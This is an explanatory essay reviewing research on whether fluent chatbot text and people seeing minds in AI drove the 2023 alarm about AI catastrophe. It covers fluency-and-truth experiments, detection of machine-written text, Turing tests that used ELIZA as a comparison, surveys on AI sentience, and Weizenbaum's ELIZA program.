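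Unlike a book, the interviews also had a live person answering each researcher's objections as they came up. If that made the difference, conversation may have a special effect after all, but the effect would come from tailoring the argument to a person's own doubts. People might get this by asking ChatGPT to argue that AI is dangerous, though not by asking it to explain a joke. None of the trials above asked people to request such an argument.

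### The typical expert estimate

In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median answers on extinction were the same in 2022 and 2023. A median can stay the same while some answers change, though, because so many people answer with round numbers. Suppose 30% of respondents say less than 5%, 30% say exactly 5%, and 40% say more. Almost one respondent in ten could then jump from 5% to 50% without changing the median, but this would raise the average by about 4 points. The average Grace and colleagues reported for extremely bad outcomes fell by 5 points, so a large group is unlikely to have become much more worried unless an equally large group became much less worried.

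*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites the same research as finding that ChatGPT's release significantly affected how experts saw progress towards human-level AI. They apparently changed their minds about the speed of progress but not about the danger, as one would expect from the forecasters' disagreement. Bengio and Hinton changed their minds about both, so they look like exceptions among their colleagues.

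### A trial that would test the claim

Nobody has randomly assigned AI experts or officials to use a chatbot and then measured their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. None of the trials included an open-ended conversation with GPT-4 as it was in March 2023, or measured the same people's worry about AI catastrophe some months after a chat. The trials measured attitudes, not probabilities, and didn't separate the effects of vividness, fluency and anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative dangers vivid, but says that the specific causal role of such descriptions still needs testing.

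A better trial would use a model that participants had never tried. It would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- one group would talk to the model for an hour about anything they liked;
- a second would read the transcript of someone else's conversation;
- a third would read a plain report of what the model can and can't do;
- a fourth would spend the hour on something unrelated.

The second group would read transcripts of the first group's chats, seeing the same words without taking part. If the people who chatted became more worried than the transcript readers, the difference would come from taking part. If the transcript readers became more worried than those who read the plain report, a likely reason would be the text's vividness or fluency, or the chatbot's apparent mind. If worry changed equally in all three groups, the information alone would be enough to explain the change.

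Before the session, half of each group would read the argument that capable AI could be dangerous. This would test whether a conversation mainly affects people who already know the argument. In another version, some people could talk to a warm chatbot that calls itself "I" and others to an equally capable one that writes like a reference book.

Participants would give separate probabilities for how soon human-level AI will arrive and for a catastrophe if it does. They would also say how afraid they felt and whether they would sign a public statement. The researchers would ask again after a week and after six months.

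Such a trial would need about 385 people per group, or about 1,540 across four groups, to detect a 10-point difference between two groups in the share of people whose estimates went up, such as 50% against 40%. Field invited 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. At that rate the trial would need more than 15,000 invitations, although comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce the number somewhat.

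It is too late to find experts who have never used a chatbot, but companies keep releasing better models. Researchers could recruit people in advance and run the trial in the days before each release. If a company cooperated, they could also test officials, who often first see new systems in a demonstration that someone else has prepared.

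## Fluent text and the impression of intelligence

Clear writing seems to make an author look slightly more intelligent, and a long explanation makes people more confident in a chatbot's answer whether or not it is right. Both effects could have made GPT-4 seem cleverer than it was. But they don't easily explain why the alarm came in 2022 and 2023, because language models had already been writing fluently for some years.

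### Three meanings of fluency

A text is fluent if it is grammatical and sounds natural. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the word this way in its instructions for scoring machine text. Under those instructions, a false sentence can be fluent, and technical language isn't a fault merely because it is hard to follow. Processing fluency is how easy a reader finds the text to take in. A conversation is fluent if the replies come promptly and fit what the other person just said.

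A scholarly translation of Descartes is grammatical but hard to read, and it isn't a reply to anyone. Two friends who text each other "u there" and "5 min" break the rules of written English, but each message is easy to understand and the conversation runs smoothly.

Machine text is usually grammatical, but it isn't always easy to read. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that articles written by language models were more complex and harder to read than those written by people. But in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers compared pairs of texts and found the machine's version easier about 70% of the time.

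### Easy to read, easy to believe

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 students judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some statements appeared on a white screen in red or strong blue, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true significantly more often. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so the students seem to have mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

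The effect of reading ease on judgments of truth may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which colour contrast had no effect on judgments of truth. Participants still read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

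The evidence for repetition is stronger. People judge a statement true more often if they have seen it before, and the usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. That is close to the average effect of vividness on attitudes. But psychologists also explain the repetition effect by stronger links between ideas in memory, so it isn't purely evidence about ease of processing.

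Relying on ease can be reasonable because, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out, a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But people notice the feeling of ease more than its source. They seem to have learned to rely on ease from experience, because training can reverse the habit. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants first judged statements in a task where the easier ones tended to be false. Afterwards, they were more inclined to believe new statements that were harder to process.

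### Long words and clever authors

Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. His five experiments suggest that such language makes the author seem less intelligent. In the first, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective in some admission essays with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and students decided whether to admit the applicant. In the others, students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

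| Text | Students | What made one version harder | Rating of easier version | Rating of harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission essays | 71 | Longest synonyms | 0.67 (on a scale from −7 to 7) | −2.1 |
| Descartes, with his name | 39, including the next row | A more complex translation | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, without his name | | A more complex translation | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology dissertation abstract | 85 | The original long words, which the other version replaced | 4.8 | 4.3 |
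| Admission essay | 51 | An ornate font | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Admission essay | 27 | A printer low on toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The evidence is weaker than the pattern of results suggests. The statistics Oppenheimer reported for the main comparisons in the first four experiments give two-sided p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10, so each result is borderline on its own. Four results in the same direction are more convincing than one, but a large replication would be better. A related paper, *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal* (Alter and Oppenheimer, 2008), linked ease of reading to how distant and abstract things seem, but a 2015 attempt to replicate one of its results failed.

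The last row of the table is the most relevant to chatbots. Students rated the essay's author as *more* intelligent when faint, streaky print made it harder to read. Oppenheimer argues that they saw the printer was to blame and overcorrected for it. The experiment had only 27 students, but if he is right, people who know that developers train language models to write well might also overcorrect. They could dismiss a good answer as merely well written, and so underrate the model.

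### Why people infer thought from language

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe the common fallacy of assuming that anyone or anything good at language must also be good at thinking. The assumption usually holds for people. To say "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", a person has to know a rule about bars and apply it to someone's age. People also speak for reasons, such as wanting a lift home. Listeners therefore learn a lot about what a speaker knows and wants from a few sentences, and until recently nearly every fluent speaker they met was a person.

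Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). Functional competence also takes knowledge, reasoning and social understanding. The human brain seems to handle the two separately. Areas that respond when people read or hear sentences don't respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language after a stroke or other brain damage, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

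Those patients show that thought can survive without language. The fallacy concerns the opposite case, good language without good thought, and the clearest examples are machines. GPT-2, a model from 2019, continued the phrase "The meaning of life is" with grammatical sentences, but one of them, "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", is hard to interpret. GPT-3 and GPT-4 produced continuations that were both grammatical and meaningful.

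A model can write grammatically without reasoning well because its developers first train it to predict text. Much of that text was written by people who knew their subject, so the model can reproduce an expert's style more easily than the expertise. A fluent model may still be able to reason. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model must be bad at language because it reasons badly. In the April 2024 version of their paper, they judged that models' abilities beyond language were still patchy, which is now out of date.

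### Cues that people use to spot machine text

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested how well people can tell whether a person or a machine wrote something. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. Neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped much.

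The participants weren't guessing at random, because they agreed with each other more than chance would predict. They shared the same mistaken cues:

- They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine, but texts with mistakes were more often by people.
- They also associated long words and unusual word pairs with machines, and these too were more common in human writing.
- They took the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a person, but these were no more common in human texts.

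Some of their other cues were sound, since nonsense and repetition were more common in machine text. A rule using only those two cues would have been right 58.8% of the time.

Jakesch and colleagues then used the mistaken cues to pick out machine-written profiles that people were likely to take for human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be written by people, compared with 51.7% of the human-written profiles. A program doesn't have to be more intelligent to write about family, so Jakesch and colleagues conclude that human-sounding text isn't necessarily a sign of greater machine intelligence.

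Later studies found similar mistakes. A participant in *LLM or Human?* (2026) attributed a human-written research summary to a language model because it was "not good academic writing". In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, people tended to assume that a human had written the more readable text in a pair, although they usually found the machine's text more readable. Feedback partly corrected this assumption.

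These experiments are about who wrote a text. Bengio, Hinton and Roose were not fooled about that, because they knew they were talking to a program. However, people can attribute a mind to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

### Longer explanations and surer wording

A more direct test of the impression of intelligence is whether style affects how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o were correct. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation.

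The researchers first measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, a person who can't tell them apart will be more confident in the correct one half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the correct one about 59 to 60% of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the correct one 75 to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information about their reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

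In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues kept the answers the same and varied the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

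This effect may occur because people treat the presence of reasons as a sign that the reasons are good. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check them, and those who had to choose an answer themselves agreed with the model 82% of the time. Processing fluency probably doesn't explain the effect, since 115 words take more effort to read than nine.

Wording also had a strong effect. People trusted answers less when the model wrote "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So it can be reasonable to respond to a confident tone if the writer has good reason to be confident.

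AI rewriting can also add confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), language models rewrote scientific texts in a chain. Readers rated the final versions as more credible and convincing than the originals, even when the original was cautious. Readers' intentions changed less than their ratings, so someone who finds a text impressive may not act on it.

### Fluent and wrong, clumsy and right

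For *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote false summaries that matched accurate ones in length and tone. One described silk-making under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Eighty-one people rated summaries from 0 (completely made up) to 10 (completely factual). With no other information, they gave the false ones an average of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The topic may have affected the ratings, because the true text was about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk and matcha tea.

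The same people could distinguish true from false when they had something better than style. When a panel beside the text showed how many of its claims had been verified, the averages were 3.93 for false summaries and 8.08 for true ones. (The researchers made sure that the panel was always right, which a real one wouldn't be.)

People can also be persuaded by a wrong answer for reasons other than how well it is written. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer with no explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers probably matched what participants already believed.

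Judging by style also leads people to underrate correct answers that are clumsily written. When Oppenheimer replaced words in applicants' essays with longer ones from a thesaurus, readers thought less of the applicants, even though the content had barely changed. The same habit would lead people to overlook the ability of a system like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but couldn't write a sentence.

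When an answer is both fluent and right, it is hard to know which quality impressed the reader. The best check is whether the reader could have recognised a wrong answer that was equally well written. Hinton could, at least for his own jokes, because he knew why they were meant to be funny. Hofstadter knew why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he was scornful of GPT-4's fluent account of his reasons. A casual user who asks about an unfamiliar disease lacks the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Multiple-choice exams avoid the problem because each answer is a single letter, so the quality of the writing cannot affect the mark.

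### When good writing is evidence of ability

Good writing is evidence of ability when able people can produce it more easily than others. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Before language models were common, a proposal tailored to the job was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Employers valued tailoring. A worker whose proposal was one standard deviation more tailored was as likely to be hired as one who bid $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

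After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool became available. Employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs.

Suppose half of all applicants are able, and 80% of the able ones write a good letter but only 20% of the others do. An applicant with a good letter then has an 80% chance of being able. If a writing tool enables 95% of the able applicants and 90% of the others to write a good letter, that chance falls to about 51%, and the letter provides almost no evidence of ability.

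The same applies to chatbots. If a model writes equally polished prose when it is right and when it is wrong, the polish doesn't help a user judge a particular answer. Like the employers, the user does better to look at the model's record, such as how often its code runs or it is right about things the user already knows.

Fluency is still good evidence of one ability, using language. Bengio hadn't expected a program to master language so soon, and it was reasonable for him to revise his view of how fast the field was moving. But people who had followed the research should have made that revision earlier, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out.

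For most people, ChatGPT added fluent conversation. They could ask a follow-up question and get a relevant reply, which could have made the program seem more intelligent than its prose alone did. Oppenheimer's experiments don't show whether it did, because he tested only written texts and left open whether his results apply to conversation. A relevant reply is also better evidence of intelligence than a polished one, because a program has to keep track of what the user has said and use it to answer a follow-up question well. A model that only imitated an expert's style would soon fail to do this.

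## How many people attribute minds to chatbots, and why

In US surveys from 2023 and 2024, between a tenth and a fifth of adults said some existing AI is sentient, meaning it can have good and bad experiences. Many more weren't sure. If the impression of a mind caused the alarm about catastrophe, people who attribute more mind to chatbots should be more worried. In the survey that comes closest to testing this, they were less worried, though the way it measured mind attribution favoured that result.

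### Agency, experience and good manners

Psychologists usually divide mind attribution into agency, the ability to think and act, and experience, the ability to feel. The division comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a grown man, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In one survey, visitors judged which of two characters was more able to feel pain, while other surveys covered hunger, memory or self-control.

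Across 2,399 completed surveys, the 18 mental capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and characters rated high on hunger also tended to be rated high on the others. Agency included self-control, planning, memory and thought. People saw God as having a lot of agency but little experience. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and agency for another 8%, so a single scale from "no mind" to "full mind" would have captured most of the pattern.

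The distinction is still useful because people draw different moral conclusions from each dimension. When Gray and colleagues asked which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Lemoine attributed feelings to LaMDA and so wanted to protect it. Worry about catastrophe depends on agency, since a machine that could plan and act against people would be dangerous even if it felt nothing.

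In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish between attributing experience to a chatbot and attributing intelligence, which includes reasoning and planning. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a review of related research, their experiment found that the two kinds of attribution predicted trust in a model's advice differently.

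Treating a machine politely also doesn't show that someone thinks it has a mind. In 2000 the communication researchers Nass and Moon reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers and returned their favours. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. The participants knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism can't explain such results, and that people were applying social habits without thinking. So a user who thanks ChatGPT may only be following a habit.

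### Three causes of anthropomorphism

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* (2007) that how much someone anthropomorphises a thing depends on how readily knowledge about people comes to mind, how much they want to explain and predict the thing's behaviour, and how much they want company.

The first factor applies strongly to chatbots. People know much more about humans than about any machine, and they use that knowledge when something resembles a person. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's work, reports that eyes or a voice can be enough to prompt this. A chatbot has no eyes, but it resembles a person when it writes "I", apologises or asks what the user meant.

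*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a model seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion than when it appeared knowledgeable. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, phrases such as "I might be wrong" also make a model seem conscious. A company that trains its chatbot to admit uncertainty for the sake of honesty may therefore also make it seem more conscious. But the same cue made some people in the survey more inclined to see consciousness and others less inclined.

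The second factor is the wish to explain and control. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites many studies in which people who wanted control or predictability attributed more mind to others, including God. People also anthropomorphise machines more when the machines don't work as intended. A spreadsheet does the same thing every time, so its user has little reason to explain its behaviour in terms of desires. Sydney's replies to Roose were bizarre and hard to explain, so it was natural to describe the chatbot as jealous or in love.

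A person who is already frightened of AI has a strong motive to predict what it will do, and may attribute more agency to it for that reason. So even if frightened people did see more mind in chatbots, their fear might be the cause rather than the result.

The third factor is the desire for social contact. The theory predicts that people who feel disconnected from others are more likely to anthropomorphise, and a chatbot is always available and always answers. This may explain a good deal about people who use chatbots as companions. It is less likely to apply to Bengio or Hinton, who had many colleagues to talk to and mostly described testing the program's abilities.

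### What people say when surveys ask

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming found that most of the Americans they surveyed attributed at least some "phenomenal consciousness" (subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations) to language models. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* summarised the finding as "Most people say yes", which goes too far because that majority includes people who think a chatbot might have only a faint glimmer of experience, as well as anyone as convinced as Lemoine.

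*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites a study in which online workers watched short videos of GPT-3, the voice assistant Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner. On average, they thought all three had some degree of consciousness. If people say that even a vacuum cleaner has some consciousness, we can't learn much about the effect of conversation from the same answer about ChatGPT.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asks more directly whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. Respondents can answer yes, no or not sure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports those for November and December 2024, when the institute surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults and another 1,510 adults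 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The last two columns of the table show the same answers recalculated in two other ways.

| Sample | Yes | No | Not sure | Yes, among those who were sure | Didn't say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, 2023 | 18.8% | 42.2% | 39.0% | 31% | 58% |
| National, late 2024 | 17% | 45% | 38% | 27% | 55% |
| Prolific, late 2024 | 11% | 64% | 25% | 15% | 36% |

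The first row shows both that one American in five thinks sentient AI exists and that most Americans don't rule it out. The second result is similar to the majority Colombatto and Fleming found. Their scale let people record a slight possibility, so many people who would otherwise have answered "not sure" probably attributed a little consciousness instead. The two surveys may therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest.

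Answers also depend on which systems and mental capacities the question covers. In a separate survey in 2023, the institute defined "robots/AIs" to include virtual copies of human brains, which nobody has made but which would be much better candidates for sentience than chatbots. When Anthis and colleagues asked about particular mental capacities, people gave language models lower scores than AI in general. People also tend to attribute less experience than agency to AI systems, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, so a question about feelings will usually produce a lower figure than one about thinking.

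AI researchers and the public give similar answers about whether AI has experiences. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI systems have subjective experience now, and more likely than not that they will by the end of the century. The public looks more sceptical in this survey than in Colombatto and Fleming's, perhaps because people who are asked for a likelihood can express doubt without choosing "not sure".

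### Whether ChatGPT changed the answers

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis report that about the same share of people believed current AI was sentient in 2023 as in 2021. By late 2024 the share was no higher. It should have risen after ChatGPT's release if the chatbot had given the public a strong new impression of sentience.

Other answers did change, and the Sentience Institute found statistically significant differences in nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023. Americans attributed more mind to existing AI, including more capacity for analytical thought, and felt more threatened by it. ChatGPT may have made AI seem more capable of thinking, and therefore more threatening. But the survey doesn't isolate the effect of using a chatbot from that of two years of news, and one would expect four or five of the 93 comparisons to appear significant by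 chance.

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used chatbots, the more consciousness they attributed to them. Using a chatbot could make it seem more conscious, or people who already thought it conscious might enjoy talking to it more. The Singapore experiment, in which daily chats made ChatGPT seem more lifelike, somewhat supports the first explanation.

In the institute's two samples from 2024, 64% of people recruited through Prolific had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. Pauketat and colleagues estimate that the Prolific group's greater exposure to AI should have raised its average mind attribution, yet a smaller share of that group thought that sentient AI exists. Other differences between the groups outweighed the effect of exposure, and the researchers didn't measure most of them. Many psychology experiments recruit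 through Prolific, so they may underestimate how much mind the general public attributes to AI.

### Turing tests with ELIZA as a comparison

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine could show intelligence by holding a typed conversation so well that a judge couldn't tell it from a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran two large experiments based on this idea. Both included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check how easily the judges could be fooled.

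*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports an experiment with 500 participants. Each judge exchanged messages with one partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was the person. This format is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person. A score of 50% in this experiment means that judges chose the machine as often as the human.

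| Partner | Judged human, 2024 | Chosen over a real person, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 67% | |
| GPT-4, playing a character | 54% | |
| GPT-3.5, playing a character | 50% | |
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a character | | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no character | | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | | 36% |
| GPT-4o, no character | | 21% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 23% |

For the second experiment, the researchers told the models to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, wrote very short messages and didn't know much about the world. These instructions raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, although its abilities were the same. Without them, GPT-4o did about as badly as ELIZA, although it is far more capable. How human a program seems in five minutes is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

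The judges seldom tried to measure intelligence. In the first experiment, 43% of the reasons they gave concerned style, such as spelling or tone, 24% concerned social or emotional qualities, and only 10% concerned knowledge and reasoning. In the second, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from identifying the human as the one who didn't know something an AI would know.

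Jones and Bergen found that many judges who took ELIZA for a person had a reason, so its score of 22 or 23% may reflect more than gullibility. They expected a modern chatbot to be helpful and polite, and took ELIZA's unhelpful replies as a sign of a person. One thought that an AI wouldn't be so rude. In the first experiment, people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them.

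Like the experiments on spotting machine-written text, the Turing tests measured whether people mistake a machine for a person. A judge who chose GPT-4.5 thought it was human, so the choice doesn't show that the judge attributed a mind to a machine. ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to a machine, so the surveys are better evidence of how people respond to human-like cues in that situation.

### Whether people who see a mind expect a catastrophe

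The most relevant evidence comes from the Sentience Institute's survey of 1,099 US adults in May to July 2023, at the height of the alarm about AI. Pauketat and colleagues asked to what extent current language models had each of 14 capacities, from analytical thought to emotions, and averaged the answers. They also averaged agreement with three statements about risk, which were that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues, and that humanity will be able to control powerful AI (reverse-scored). People who attributed more mind to language models saw less risk. They also trusted AI more and felt more positively about it.

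The negative correlation seems to refute the idea that the impression of a mind causes fear, but it is hard to interpret because the list of capacities included being friendly with humans, upholding human values and maintaining "human-safe goals". Anyone who credits a model with all three has little reason to fear it. The correlation may mean only that people who think well of AI do so in every respect.

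A better test would use the capacities relevant to danger. In the same data, seeking power, having one's own motivations and deciding one's own goals formed a separate group, which the researchers called self-direction. Someone who thinks chatbots already have these capacities might well expect future ones to be more dangerous. But the published correlation with risk uses the average of all 14 capacities, and the researchers leave the link between self-direction and existential risk to future work.

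The totals also suggest that belief in machine sentience can't explain most public fear of extinction. In the institute's main 2023 survey, 47.9% of people who had an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 18.8% of all respondents thought that any existing AI is sentient. Even if everyone who believed in sentient AI feared extinction, they would probably make up fewer than half of the people who feared it.

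Experiments can avoid some of these problems. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. Some participants read that Corion could switch itself on and choose its own goals, and others that it could do neither. The descriptions also varied in whether Corion had feelings. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be to themselves, other Americans and future generations.

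Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, by about 0.28, 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations. The smallest estimate is probably the most reliable because it came from the largest experiment, with 1,451 people. The description didn't increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the three.

Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm in the one experiment that didn't mention autonomy, and made no detectable difference in the two that specified its autonomy as well. In the first case, people who read that Corion had feelings also rated it about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale of autonomy, so they apparently assumed that something with feelings could also act for itself. This fits the view that people fear agency rather than experience, although "harm" here could mean losing a job.

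The effects of human-like design may also depend on the setting. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) examines chatbots that help people with decisions such as financial investments. It cites an earlier finding that a more human-like AI can make people perceive more risk, depending on its design, and considers whether trust explains the connection. But judging the risk of a chatbot's investment advice is different from judging whether AI will end humanity.

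None of these studies asked people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so the idea that attributing a mind to a chatbot raises that estimate remains untested. The best available evidence suggests that people might worry slightly more when a chatbot seems to have agency, and less when it seems friendly or seems to have feelings.

### Whether attribution is a mistake

Why people see a mind in a chatbot is a separate question from whether it has one, though critics of the alarm often assume that seeing one is an error. A friendly tone could lead someone to believe that a model has experiences. Tone is bad evidence for that belief, but the belief could still be true.

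Experts disagree about AI consciousness. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter morally. It also reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* that the experts don't know, and that AI consciousness in the near future might be impossible but isn't *obviously* so. He points out that in 2017 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

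Dehaene is a leading advocate of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to many processes. In a commentary on work by Gurnee and colleagues, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss a structure in the middle layers of a language model that closely resembles this workspace in several ways. They conclude that the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing but differs from people in important respects, including its sense of self. A critic who rejects global workspace theory need not find the resemblance significant. Still, the reason to take the resemblance seriously is the model's internal structure, which a user can't see by chatting.

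The case for attributing agency to chatbots is easier to check from outside. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that users can often predict ChatGPT's replies by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals, and that this may be because the model contains something that works like beliefs and goals. The argument isn't conclusive, because readers can also predict what Sherlock Holmes will do by treating him as a real detective. Still, successful prediction is a better reason to attribute goals to a chatbot than its use of the word "I".

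*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends describing AI systems one capacity at a time, since human-like performance doesn't require a human-like mind. For catastrophic risk, the relevant capacities are pursuing a goal over many steps and changing plans when something gets in the way. Researchers can test for both without determining whether the model feels anything.

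## The argument that the 2023 alarm was an ELIZA effect

Several well-known critics said that people who feared AI in 2023 had mistaken fluent text for a mind. This objection applies mainly to people like Lemoine, who thought a chatbot was a person, because a machine can be dangerous without having a mind. Other critics said that chatbots were much less capable than they looked, which is more relevant to the risk of catastrophe. That view was reasonable in 2023, but it has since turned out badly wrong for mathematics and programming. It has been more accurate for work that needs judgment.

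### Weizenbaum's program

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that let people converse with a computer through a typewriter. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the sentence by a rule attached to that word.

Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". One rule matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It splits the sentence into four parts, and the third is "hate". A second rule puts that part between stock words, and the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". The program would do the same with a made-up verb. If the user leaves out "me", the first rule doesn't match and the program tries another.

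In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come there, and the program returns "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. When the program finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or, under certain conditions, goes back to something it produced earlier. That rule probably produced the question, which looks like a therapist's insight.

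Weizenbaum made the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, as does all the knowledge and insight the speaker attributes to the listener.

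Weizenbaum hoped that people would stop calling ELIZA intelligent once he published its rules. He wrote that when a program is explained plainly enough, the observer thinks "I could have written that". But his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He told this story in a 1976 book, which Dillon quotes in *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, and concluded that even a very short exposure could cause "delusional thinking" in "quite normal people". Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that some professional psychologists were excited about using the program to make therapy more widely available.

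### Hofstadter's definition

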